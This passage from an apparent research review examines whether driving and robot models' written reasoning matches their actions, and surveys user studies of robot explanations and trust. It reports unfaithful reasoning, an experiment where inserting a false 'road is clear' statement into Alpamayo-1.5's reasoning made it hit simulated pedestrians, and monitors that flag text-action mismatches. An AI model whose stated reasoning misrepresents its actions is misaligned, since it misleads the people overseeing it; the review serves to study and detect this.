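|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100% | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path | 68% | 43.4% | 59.1% |
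| Accurate path, with a test that swaps the reasoning | 69% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning that predicts the path | 91% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 70% | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 71% | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent answers by 18 points, and its path error was about 4% higher. Training with a reward for matching an expert's reasoning came close to Pinocchio's result and did better on the two checks that involve the scene description. On American scenes, Pinocchio led by only 2.4 points.

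Gemini also graded these results, so the test largely measured what the training had optimised for. Even the best model failed at least one check in nearly four out of ten scenes.

For a harder test, the researchers had Gemini add hazards such as fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down.

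| Model | Text responded to the hazard | Path responded | Both responded, and for the same reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained to match an expert's reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, but there were so few scenes that this means five successes instead of three. More importantly, every model failed in over 90% of the scenes. None had trained on AI-generated images, so the failure rate on real hazards could be different.

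### Editing the text or the scene

Consistency checks can't tell whether the text caused the action, but experiments can. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models by changing either the text or the scene. Suppose a car writes that it will stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The test works as follows:

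1. Record the car's text and planned path.
2. Keep the images, but replace the text with a statement that the way is clear. Have the model plan a new path from the replaced text.
3. Repeat this with a paraphrase of the original text. A change of wording alone can shift the path slightly, so subtract this shift from the one in step 2.
4. Go back to the original scene, erase the pedestrian from the images and let the model write new text and plan a new path. See whether both change, and whether they still agree.

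If $D$ is the average distance between two paths, the effect of changing the meaning of the text is

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

The researchers compared this with the effect of blanking the cameras. If an edit moves the path by 0.8 m, a paraphrase by 0.2 m and blank cameras by 3.0 m, the edit's effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 m, or 20% of the camera effect. The table gives the measured effects in this form. ORION was tested on a different set of scenes from the others.

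| Change to the text | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replaced with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern, as expected if a model's text guides its actions. Its most influential text edit had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which Manalu and colleagues count as weak coupling. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and the same text edit moved the end of the path by about 2 m, enough to put a car in the wrong place.

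When the researchers erased an object, the new text consistently stopped mentioning it, so the text did respond to the images. But the planned path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described nudging right around a stopped truck. After the edit, the text described nudging left, but the planned path hardly changed. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

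They also checked whether unedited text matched the car's path. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss.

That comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo. Its texts often describe small nudges, and on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left around a truck still ends up to the right of where it was pointing. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both its text and its path. This would explain why its text predicts the path so well but has little influence on it.

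### Text that brakes the car for the wrong reason

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a driving simulator. They tested ORION and the same two Alpamayo models, first by checking whether the text agreed with the car's speed and then by replacing the text. As a control, they replaced each model's text with an identical copy, and this changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

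ORION's text agreed with its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and distance. Alpamayo-1.5's agreed less often, partly because it slowed down early and then kept generating text about needing to slow down. Agreement alone would make ORION look more trustworthy.

The replacements gave the opposite result. The researchers took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The planned distance became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 m on average. But this effect didn't come from the text's meaning, since shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the distance by 0.85 m.

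Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. Text about a pedestrian or a car ahead made it slow down on an empty road, and text telling it to accelerate made it plan a slightly longer path. With text about a car that wasn't there, it had travelled 20 m less than usual after 5.9 seconds.

Alpamayo-R1's response to replaced text was three to five times weaker than Alpamayo-1.5's, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the later model's reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues say that the released R1 had learned only from examples, and that reinforcement learning is the only difference between the two models. But Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger base model and more data for Alpamayo-1.5, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference in response.

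If a car acts on its written reasoning, it can also act on errors in that reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on a simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear into the reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5. The model had always stopped for these obstacles before, but now it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Engineers who tie actions more closely to text therefore also need a way to catch false statements before the car acts on them.

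NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on data from real roads, so the simulated test images may have made them worse at using visual information and more reliant on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured effects as upper limits. ORION's results don't have this problem because its training data came from the same simulator.

### Questions about causes

A driving model's reasoning could also be poor because the model doesn't know which things on the road matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,285 questions about real driving scenes. It sorts what the car can see into three groups. A green light is *active* because it is the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk is *dormant* because the car should act differently if the pedestrian stepped out. A car parked at the side is a *distractor*. One question, for example,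 is whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

The researchers tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. A general model scored highest, at 70.6%. Guessing would score 45.8%, and four of the driving models scored below 40%.

Four of the driving models shared a base with one of the general models, so they could be compared directly. Training for driving lowered their scores by 2 to 34 percentage points, with the largest drop in Alpamayo-1.5. Two models with the same base lost 2 and 11 points. Chembu and colleagues blame the rewards used in training. They found that losses were largest where training tied reasoning to familiar paths and smallest where it graded answers separately from actions.

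Four pairs is a small sample for a conclusion about rewards. The scoring also counted unreadable answers as wrong. A model trained to write one sentence about its next manoeuvre may have become less likely to answer yes-or-no questions with a yes or no, as well as losing some of its causal knowledge.

Across all 13 models, scores on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths ($r = -0.1$). Planning accurate paths is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the scene well enough to answer the questions, and vice versa.

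Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of several models in a single scene. Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change at all, which conflicts with the other two studies. One scene is weaker evidence than hundreds, but it shows that the text's influence can vary a lot between situations.

### More caution without better grounding

Some developers train driving models to reason about what would have happened otherwise, hoping to teach them about causes. Oh and Lee (2026) tested this idea on five vision-language models in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They trained each model on accident videos to describe the scene and then decide whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed. A second version of each model also had to reason about the accident's cause and what would have happened without it.

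The extra reasoning made most of the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, correctly chose to stop in 46% of the relevant cases, up from 22%, but correctly kept its speed in only 45%, down from 59%. On ordinary videos without accidents, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% without the extra reasoning. The shift persisted after reinforcement learning.

Hiding the cause of an accident changed people's decisions more than hiding something irrelevant. Models that had learned to find causes should have shown the same pattern. But with counterfactual reasoning, Qwen changed its decision in 52% of videos when the researchers hid the cause, 55% when they hid an irrelevant object and 52% when they hid a random patch of background. Maps of the image regions that influenced each word also looked much the same with and without that reasoning.

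In a separate test on ordinary driving data, a model trained with counterfactual reasoning moved sideways by 30 cm or more in 3% of cases, compared with 9% for a model without it. Most recorded drives in that dataset go straight, so a model that rarely moves sideways can score well, which may explain some of the performance gains that developers attribute to better reasoning. But Oh and Lee mostly studied small general models and can't say whether specialised driving models would behave the same way.

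### What a failed test leaves open

A model can fail one of these tests and still have faithful reasoning. Manalu and colleagues cite earlier warnings that no single measure can establish whether reasoning is faithful. If a pedestrian is in plain view, the car should brake even when someone replaces its text with "the road is clear". The unchanged path shows that the text couldn't override the images, but the text may still affect the car's actions when the images are ambiguous. Alpamayo-1.5 showed this pattern in the simulator, where it was given false text and still reacted to a stopped car but not to a pedestrian near the kerb.

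*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods for reasoning in automated driving, sets two conditions for a fair test of whether editing a model's written reasoning changes its actions. The edited reasoning has to be plausible, and the result should be judged at the right level. For example, if the text changes from "yield to the cyclist" to "yield to the pedestrian", the car should still yield, and its exact path may hardly change. Under the first condition, a model may be right to ignore a sentence taken from another scene.

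The criticism of ORION holds despite these objections. The text did affect its path, but nonsense text worked as well as meaningful text, and strong visual evidence can't explain that.

Text can also be useful without being faithful. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests using it for safety checks while the car is driving. If the text mentions a cyclist but the path doesn't slow the car, a monitor could raise an alarm without determining which of the two reflects the model's actual reasoning. The object-removal results suggest that the text is a reasonable record of what the model has detected. An accident investigator could use it as such a record, provided the log labels it as the model's output.

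Such a monitor needs a good definition of a mismatch. It would have raised an alarm in 84 of the 155 scenes with a stated direction if it did so whenever Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction differed from the end of its path.

### The cost in time and the move away from words

Generating written reasoning slows a robot down. For each action, OpenVLA normally produces seven *tokens*, the small units that such models output one after another, but with embodied chain-of-thought it produces 350. Zawalski and colleagues reduced the delay by keeping the plan and sub-task for several steps, or by having a second copy of the model update them in the background. The robot may then act on a slightly outdated plan, and readers of the text see that plan too.

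Keeping the text short and using a fast decoder saves a lot of time. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. Tang and colleagues describe other systems that write reasons only in risky or uncertain scenes, which saves time but leaves no text for routine decisions. Some systems use written reasoning only during training.

Others replace the words with *latent reasoning*, in which the intermediate steps are lists of numbers inside the network. Tang and colleagues cite OneVL, a driving model that took 6.58 seconds with written reasoning. With latent reasoning, it took 4.46 seconds and scored slightly higher on a planning benchmark (88.84 against 88.29). Both times are far too long for a moving car, but writing out the reasoning accounted for 2.12 seconds of the delay.

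Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) give a reason besides speed for replacing written reasoning. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, they argue that language is too coarse for controlling a robot. A sentence such as "put the cup in the box" covers many separate movements and gives little detail about the next one. Their robot instead generates a set of internal vectors and uses them to plan its actions. During training, a second, slowly updated copy of the model has to predict the right actions from the same vectors, which discourages a code that only one copy can use.

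Average success on sub-tasks was 40.4% higher than with $\pi_{0.5}$ on one real robot and 26.3% higher on another. Since $\pi_{0.5}$ differs in other ways too, we can't infer from these results how the same robot would do with written reasoning.

The vectors may be more closely tied to the action than text is, but a nurse or an accident investigator can't read them, and engineers would need tools such as probes to decode them. Tang and colleagues suggest that future systems may need both a compact internal form for control and a faithful text for people. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiments, changing the vectors to see whether the text and the action both change accordingly.

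## Do explanations help the people who work with robots?

Even a faithful explanation does the nurse little good if she can't act on it, and she may be quite happy with one that is false. Researchers who test explanations on people therefore have to decide what counts as help. They mostly use five measures:

| Measure | How researchers test it | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate whether an explanation was clear, complete or useful | The explanation may be false |
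| Stated trust | People rate how much they trust the robot | The robot may not deserve it |
| Correct prediction | People say what the robot will do in a new situation | They may not know what to do about it |
| Appropriate reliance | Researchers compare how often people follow right and wrong recommendations | People may take a long time to decide |
| Task performance | Researchers record time, errors or completed tasks | People may succeed without understanding the robot |

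A gain in one measure doesn't guarantee a gain in another. If the lunch robot says it has stopped "for everyone's safety", the nurse may be satisfied and trust it more, but she still won't know to move the coat. Someone who learns that the robot can't detect glass doors will predict its collisions better and trust it less.

In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues describe two ways to test how well people predict a robot's behavior. In forward simulation, people say what the robot will do in a new situation. In counterfactual simulation, they see what the robot did and say what would have to change for it to act differently. The researchers also point out that measures of performance can conflict. An explanation that makes people check a robot's decision may slow them down but prevent errors. None of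 the five measures can show that an explanation is faithful, because people can like, and even benefit from, an explanation that doesn't report the robot's actual reasons.

### A scout with a faulty camera

The best evidence on reliance comes from an online game. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, analysed data from 140 people who searched a simulated town with a robot scout. Each of the three missions covered eight buildings. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The player then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the mission.

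One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Its other sensors worked, so its microphone might pick up an unfriendly conversation in a building where the camera saw nobody. Each version came in three forms, which gave only a verdict, added a confidence figure such as 78%, or reported what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. Each person worked with only one of the six robots.

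| | Faulty robot, no explanation | Faulty robot, confidence figure | Faulty robot, sensor readings | Perfect robot, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 93.4% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 77.4% |

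With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved people's decisions and nearly doubled the share of successful missions. With the perfect robot, explanations did not significantly affect any of these measures.

Once the faulty robot explained itself, people trusted it almost as much as the perfect one. This looks worrying, but a scout that reports its uncertainty is more useful than one that doesn't, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more for this reason. Whether people trusted the right recommendations matters more than the trust ratings.

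The share of recommendations that people followed doesn't answer this, because it combines right and wrong ones. The published averages do allow a rough estimate. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that were wrong, $F$ the share that people followed and $D$ the share of people's decisions that were correct. As before, $A_r$ and $A_w$ are the shares of right and wrong recommendations that people accepted. Then

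$$F = (1-e)A_r + eA_w, \qquad D = (1-e)A_r + e(1-A_w)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$A_w = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{F-D}{e}\right)$$

The error rate in the game was 16.7%. If it was the same for every group that worked with the faulty robot, the estimates are:

| Explanation | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% | 21 points |
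| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% | 58 points |
| Confidence figure | 96% | 28% | 68 points |

These figures are approximate, because people who had to restart missions may have encountered a different share of errors. The figures suggest that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, as calibrated trust requires, and didn't just make them more obedient.

The evidence on understanding is much weaker. Wang and colleagues asked people whether they understood the robot's decision-making but didn't test them on it. People who saw a confidence figure felt that they understood the robot, even though the figure doesn't explain how the robot works and they couldn't have learned from it that the camera was broken. On average, people also said they understood the perfect robot better than the faulty one, so they may have partly mistaken good results for understanding.

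A companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), describes an explanation that didn't work. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for choosing actions under uncertainty.) The robot reported only on its chemical sensor and camera. Without a microphone reading for comparison, a player who suspected the camera was wrong still didn't know whether to wear the gear. With the faulty robot, average trust was 4.28 and people completed 43.0% of missions, no better than without an explanation.

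The two papers share much of their data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The researchers added the more useful explanations in a second round, after the two-sensor version had failed. All 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had been in groups with explanations. If some of them gave up because they found the explanations tiresome, the results for those who stayed may be too favourable.

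### Watching a robot open medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations from two parts of the same robot. The robot had learned to open bottles with safety caps from 64 human demonstrations recorded with a pressure-sensitive glove. One part was a planner that had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling, open a bottle. The other was a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. The robot worked best when it combined them, and neither part alone was significantly better than the other.

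The researchers then showed 150 people, in five groups of 30, one video of the robot succeeding and one of it failing. Four of the groups also saw an explanation. Everyone rated how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle, then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each action from a list of eight. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

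| Explanation shown with the videos | Trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Forces on the gripper, live | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Planner's steps, live | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary at the end | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Compared with no explanation, the two live displays together raised trust by about 0.6 standard deviations and prediction accuracy by almost 0.9. Showing only the planner's steps did nearly as well. Showing only the forces did not significantly improve either measure, although the network that used them was better than the planner at opening the bottle with the most complex lock. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that best build trust aren't necessarily those that contribute most to its performance.

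This may well be true, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it. Showing people the planner's steps worked significantly better than no explanation and showing them the forces didn't, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. The forces were also shown as a picture of a gripper changing from green to red, which is harder to follow than a list of actions. A sentence such as "the cap is resisting, so I'm pushing harder" would use the same information and might have worked better.

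The written summary improved people's predictions without raising their trust, which isn't necessarily a failure. All five groups had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, but the researchers didn't compare people's trust with how often the robot actually opened the bottle. We can't tell whether a trust rating of 70 or 83 better matched the robot's reliability.

### Helping a robot that is stuck

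The person next to a robot when it stops working is rarely an engineer. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what such a person needs to know. They analysed answers from 70 people who watched animations of a simulated robot trying to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They had excluded anyone who diagnosed every failure correctly without help.

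Participants first looked at six failures without an explanation, naming the cause and a remedy for each. They then did the same for 12 more. One group still got no explanation, and the other four got different amounts of information. If the object was hidden behind something, for example, the robot could report:

- only the action that failed: it couldn't find the object
- the failed action and its cause: the object was hidden from view
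- the failed action and the last one that worked: it had finished scanning but couldn't find the object
- all three pieces of information

Knowing the cause made the most difference. People who were told the cause improved significantly more at identifying failures than people who were told only which action had failed. The type of explanation (none, one without the cause or one with it) accounted for about 17% of the variation in improvement. People who got all three pieces of information did best, and their advantage over those who got no explanation was especially clear for faults inside the robot, which weren't visible in the pictures.

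Some of this gain is trivial, since a person who reads that the object is hidden from view hardly has to diagnose anything. Choosing a remedy is a harder test, and explanations that included the cause still did better on it than no explanation (p = 0.007). However, the overall effect of including the cause was not statistically significant.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation from the robot's internal data, and tested it on 41 people in a simulated office. People who read the network's explanations identified causes much better than people who got none, and about as well as people who read hand-written ones. But with only 12 to 15 people per group, similar scores don't prove that the two kinds are equally good. The network's explanations also led to better scores on remedies than no explanation did, but the difference was not quite statistically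 significant (p = 0.06).

Ten versions of the network were right 82% of the time on average, and the researchers chose the version that did best on the office scenes that participants then saw. A robot in a real office would probably give wrong explanations more often than in this experiment.

### Messages in a car

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put drivers in a simulator with automatic braking. Just before braking, the car could announce what it was doing ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead") or both. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

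The message drivers liked best was therefore not the safest one. Drivers can already feel the car braking, while the reason directs their attention to the road. Hearing both may have been a lot to take in just before braking. A company that only asked drivers what they preferred would choose the reason alone. That might be the right choice if irritated drivers would otherwise switch the messages off, but the experiment didn't test this.

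The timing of an explanation matters too. DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* describes University of Michigan research in which explanations promoted trust only if the car gave them before it acted. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said that explanations given afterwards "don't seem to do much". They might still help a passenger predict what the car will do next time, but measuring trust wouldn't show this.

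### After a refusal or a mistake

A robot may also have to explain why it isn't helping. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when called because it was helping someone out of the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

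| Average trust (1–10) | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop, but trust then recovered almost completely. The groups differed significantly at the end (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and only later consider the reason.

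A longer questionnaire before and after the game gave much weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are so similar that they provide little evidence of a benefit. "I'm busy" is a curt reply during a fire, so politeness may account for part of the recovery. Because players had to use the robot for some fires, the study can't show whether they would otherwise have relied on it less.

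*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring reliance on a robot that sometimes fails. In a laboratory, 30 people worked with a real four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. In one, the robot delivered bricks for a small wall, and in the other it went to a storage area and counted the remaining bricks. The researchers measured trust four times per task and asked people whether they would give the robot the task again.

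When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust dropped sharply after failures, and the apology restored 44% of the loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovered trust was in how the robot interacted and communicated, while people's confidence in its competence recovered only partially. This makes sense, because an apology contains no information about what went wrong or whether it will happen again. An explanation of the failure could provide that information, but the study didn't test one.

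The effects of an explanation may also wear off. In Rosenthal and Carter's *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020), people supervised a robot while doing another task, so the researchers could infer trust from their behaviour. An explanation affected this behaviour at first, but after several trials, people trusted the robot equally with or without one. Their survey answers didn't show how their trust had changed.

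That pattern fits Papagni and Koeszegi's argument that people need explanations mainly when they first meet a robot and when it does something unexpected. At other times, they suggest, explanations of a reliable robot may be unnecessary or even harmful.

### Walking with a robot guide dog

Young and colleagues tested their robot guide dog on 12 people. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each person walked with the robot six times and heard three versions of its spoken explanations. After every walk, they rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with the explanations. The two ratings were strongly correlated ($r = 0.949$).

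Such a correlation doesn't show that better explanations cause more trust. People who trust a robot may be more satisfied with whatever it tells them. How smoothly the walk went could also have affected both ratings, since some participants had minor collisions with walls or support beams. Some people give higher marks than others on any questionnaire. The two questionnaires also overlapped, because the one about trust included questions about the robot's communication.

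Every version of the robot gave explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. It also didn't measure reliance. The people who gave the highest trust ratings might have been the most likely to follow the robot if it had led them towards a staircase.

Comparing the three versions is more informative because everyone tried all of them. The first version mentioned only obstacles, and its average satisfaction score was 3.30 out of 5. The second also used the planned route and scored 3.74. The third used the route too, but it drew on more camera frames and spoke every two seconds instead of every three. It scored 3.26. Only the difference between the second and third versions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was also higher for the second version than for the third (3.81 against 3.49), but not significantly so after correction.

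### How explanations do harm

Explanations can lead to *unwarranted trust* by excusing a robot's poor performance. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which an explanation given before people used an unreliable system made them trust it more but didn't help them recognise individual errors. The firefighting game has a similar problem. Players couldn't see the person the robot was helping, so a false claim of a rescue would probably have restored their trust just as well.

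An explanation can also reassure people without being reliable. Both participants who were blind or visually impaired trusted the guide robot partly because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing". But the versions that described the route sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and the robot's object detector didn't recognise walls. Language models can produce confident sentences from poor information, so a confident tone is no reason to trust a robot.

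Even accurate explanations can distract people. Sighted participants found the guide robot's most frequent messages excessive, and in the Oregon State game study, people who saw the most explanation did worst at predicting some of the agent's moves. The two blind or visually impaired participants didn't report being overloaded by the guide robot, perhaps because they needed more information about the corridor. Two people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but a guide robot should probably let its user choose how often it speaks.

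*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), a review of explainable AI in general, calls an explanation misleading if the system's decision is wrong or if the explanation is unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation may cause people to reject a good system or trust one that doesn't deserve it.

When an automated car gives its passengers a wrong explanation, whether they should trust its driving less depends on where the explanation comes from. If the car reports that the road is clear while a cyclist is crossing, passengers are right to worry if its driving depends on the same perception, but if a separate language model wrote the message, the mistake may be unrelated to how well the car drives. Passengers can't tell which system caused the error. They may also miss the error when they can't see the road, and a wrong explanation could then leave their trust too high.

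### Designs that reduce the harm

The scout experiment suggests that robots should give people facts they can check against something else. Reports from three sensors helped because the microphone's readings could conflict with the camera's, while reports from only two sensors left people unsure. The lunch robot should therefore say that it measured a gap of 71 cm, not just that the doorway is blocked. A nurse who can see that the doorway is much wider will suspect the scanner.

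Confidence figures worked about as well for the players' decisions, but only because the faulty robot became less confident when its sensors disagreed. A confidently wrong robot would report high confidence when it made mistakes, so designers need to check that a robot is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Sensor readings can also help someone find the broken part.

Bove and colleagues recommend testing an explanation's faithfulness before its other qualities, partly because developers can do so without users. This order makes sense for robots too. Researchers who test user satisfaction first may spend months improving the wording of a reason that had nothing to do with the robot's behaviour.

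Other improvements are simpler. A car can give its reason before it brakes. A guide robot can leave longer pauses between messages and choose words that suit the listener. Most participants, including those who were blind or visually impaired, preferred general descriptions such as "near" to exact distances. A procedure for using explanations can also help engineers, as it helped the people who looked for flaws in the StarCraft II agent.

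### Where the evidence is good

Few of these experiments put people next to a working robot, and those that did relied mainly on ratings.

| Study | What participants used or saw | Measures other than ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A simulated town in a web browser | Decisions and completed missions |
| Edmonds and colleagues | Videos of a real robot | Predictions |
| Das and colleagues | Animations of a simulated robot | Causes and remedies identified |
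| Koo and colleagues | A driving simulator | Driving performance |
| Webb and colleagues | A computer game | None reported for trust |
| Naderi and colleagues | A real four-legged robot | Willingness to delegate again |
| Young and colleagues | A real four-legged robot | None reported |

The evidence that explanations help is strongest for people without technical training who have to make a specific decision. They are better at working out why a robot has stopped if it tells them the cause, and better at judging its recommendations if it shows how uncertain it is or what its sensors are reading. Both benefits depend on the explanation being accurate. The researchers had created the faults, so they knew what a good explanation should contain. A robot that misdiagnoses its own fault could lead people to look for the problem in the wrong place.

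There is also reasonable evidence that explanations can help people predict a robot's next action in a short, repetitive task. It is much less clear that they produce calibrated trust, because most of these studies measured whether trust rose or recovered, not whether it matched the robot's reliability. Explanations may add little when a robot is already reliable. They brought no significant improvement with the scout that was always right, although players still ignored some of its recommendations.

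There is even less evidence about working with a robot over time. The scout experiment took about 90 minutes, the fault-finding studies 20 to 40 minutes and the firefighting game about 20. The participants were mostly members of the public, whereas a care-home nurse would see the same robot on every shift and often be busy. In a rare longer study, a robot patrolled a Spanish hospital ward for seven weeks, and the staff became more confident in their understanding than their actual knowledge justified.

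## Must an understandable system perform worse?

A robot whose policy people can read doesn't need a separate explanation that might be wrong. But many developers choose neural networks because they expect a readable policy to do the job worse. This supposed loss in performance is called the *performance trade-off*. The loss from legible motion is separate because it comes from the robot's path.

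### DARPA's chart

The best-known version of the claim comes from DARPA, which in August 2016 invited researchers to join a programme on explainable AI. In a briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) plotted prediction accuracy against explainability for various kinds of machine learning. Deep learning was the most accurate and the least explainable, and decision trees were the reverse.

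The chart contained no measurements, and the briefing labelled explainability "notional". Gunning and Aha (2019) were also cautious in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, writing that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to make AI systems more explainable while keeping their performance high, so that users could understand them and trust them appropriately. Its 11 development teams followed three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learned more explainable features or generated explanations, training interpretable models, and inferring a simpler model from a black box's inputs and outputs. Another team studied the psychology of explanation.

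Six of the 11 teams worked on autonomous systems, and three of those six also worked on data analysis. But the briefing required explanations of high-level decisions and excluded low-level motor control, which makes up much of what a robot's policy does.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, roughly 1,900 of them with a researcher's guidance. Despite their size, the studies don't show whether readable models perform worse, because they tested whether explanations worked for users.

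At the end of the programme, its managers reported evidence that explainability can sometimes improve performance. They reasoned that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra supervision. For example, a network trained to name a bird and describe its beak is corrected on both, which may teach it to look at the right part of the picture. The managers added that this may not be true in all cases.

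This finding contradicts the chart less than it seems to, because a network that describes beaks still has inner workings that nobody can read. Similarly, OpenVLA succeeded more often after learning to write out its reasoning, but it didn't become an interpretable policy.

### The argument in its exact form

There is a simple mathematical argument for the trade-off. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies, $\Pi_I$ the interpretable ones and $J(\pi)$ how well policy $\pi$ performs. Every interpretable policy is also a policy, so $\Pi_I$ is a subset of $\Pi$ and

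$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_I} J(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

The best interpretable policy therefore can't beat the best policy overall, whatever the task. But the two can be equally good, and we can't tell from this argument how large any difference is.

Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proves the stronger result that, under one formal definition of simplicity, for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This too shows only that such a classifier exists, and an engineer can use it only if training finds it.

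Training rarely finds the best policy in a large class. In this invented example, the smaller class has a worse best policy but produces a better robot:

| | Lowest possible error | Added by imperfect training | Error of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 4% | 3 points | 7% |
| Interpretable policies | 5% | 1 point | 6% |

A smaller class of policies can be easier to learn from because fewer of them fit the training data by luck, but this advantage may disappear with more data. With ten times as much data, for example, the error of the policy learned from the full class might fall to 4.5%, which no interpretable policy could match.

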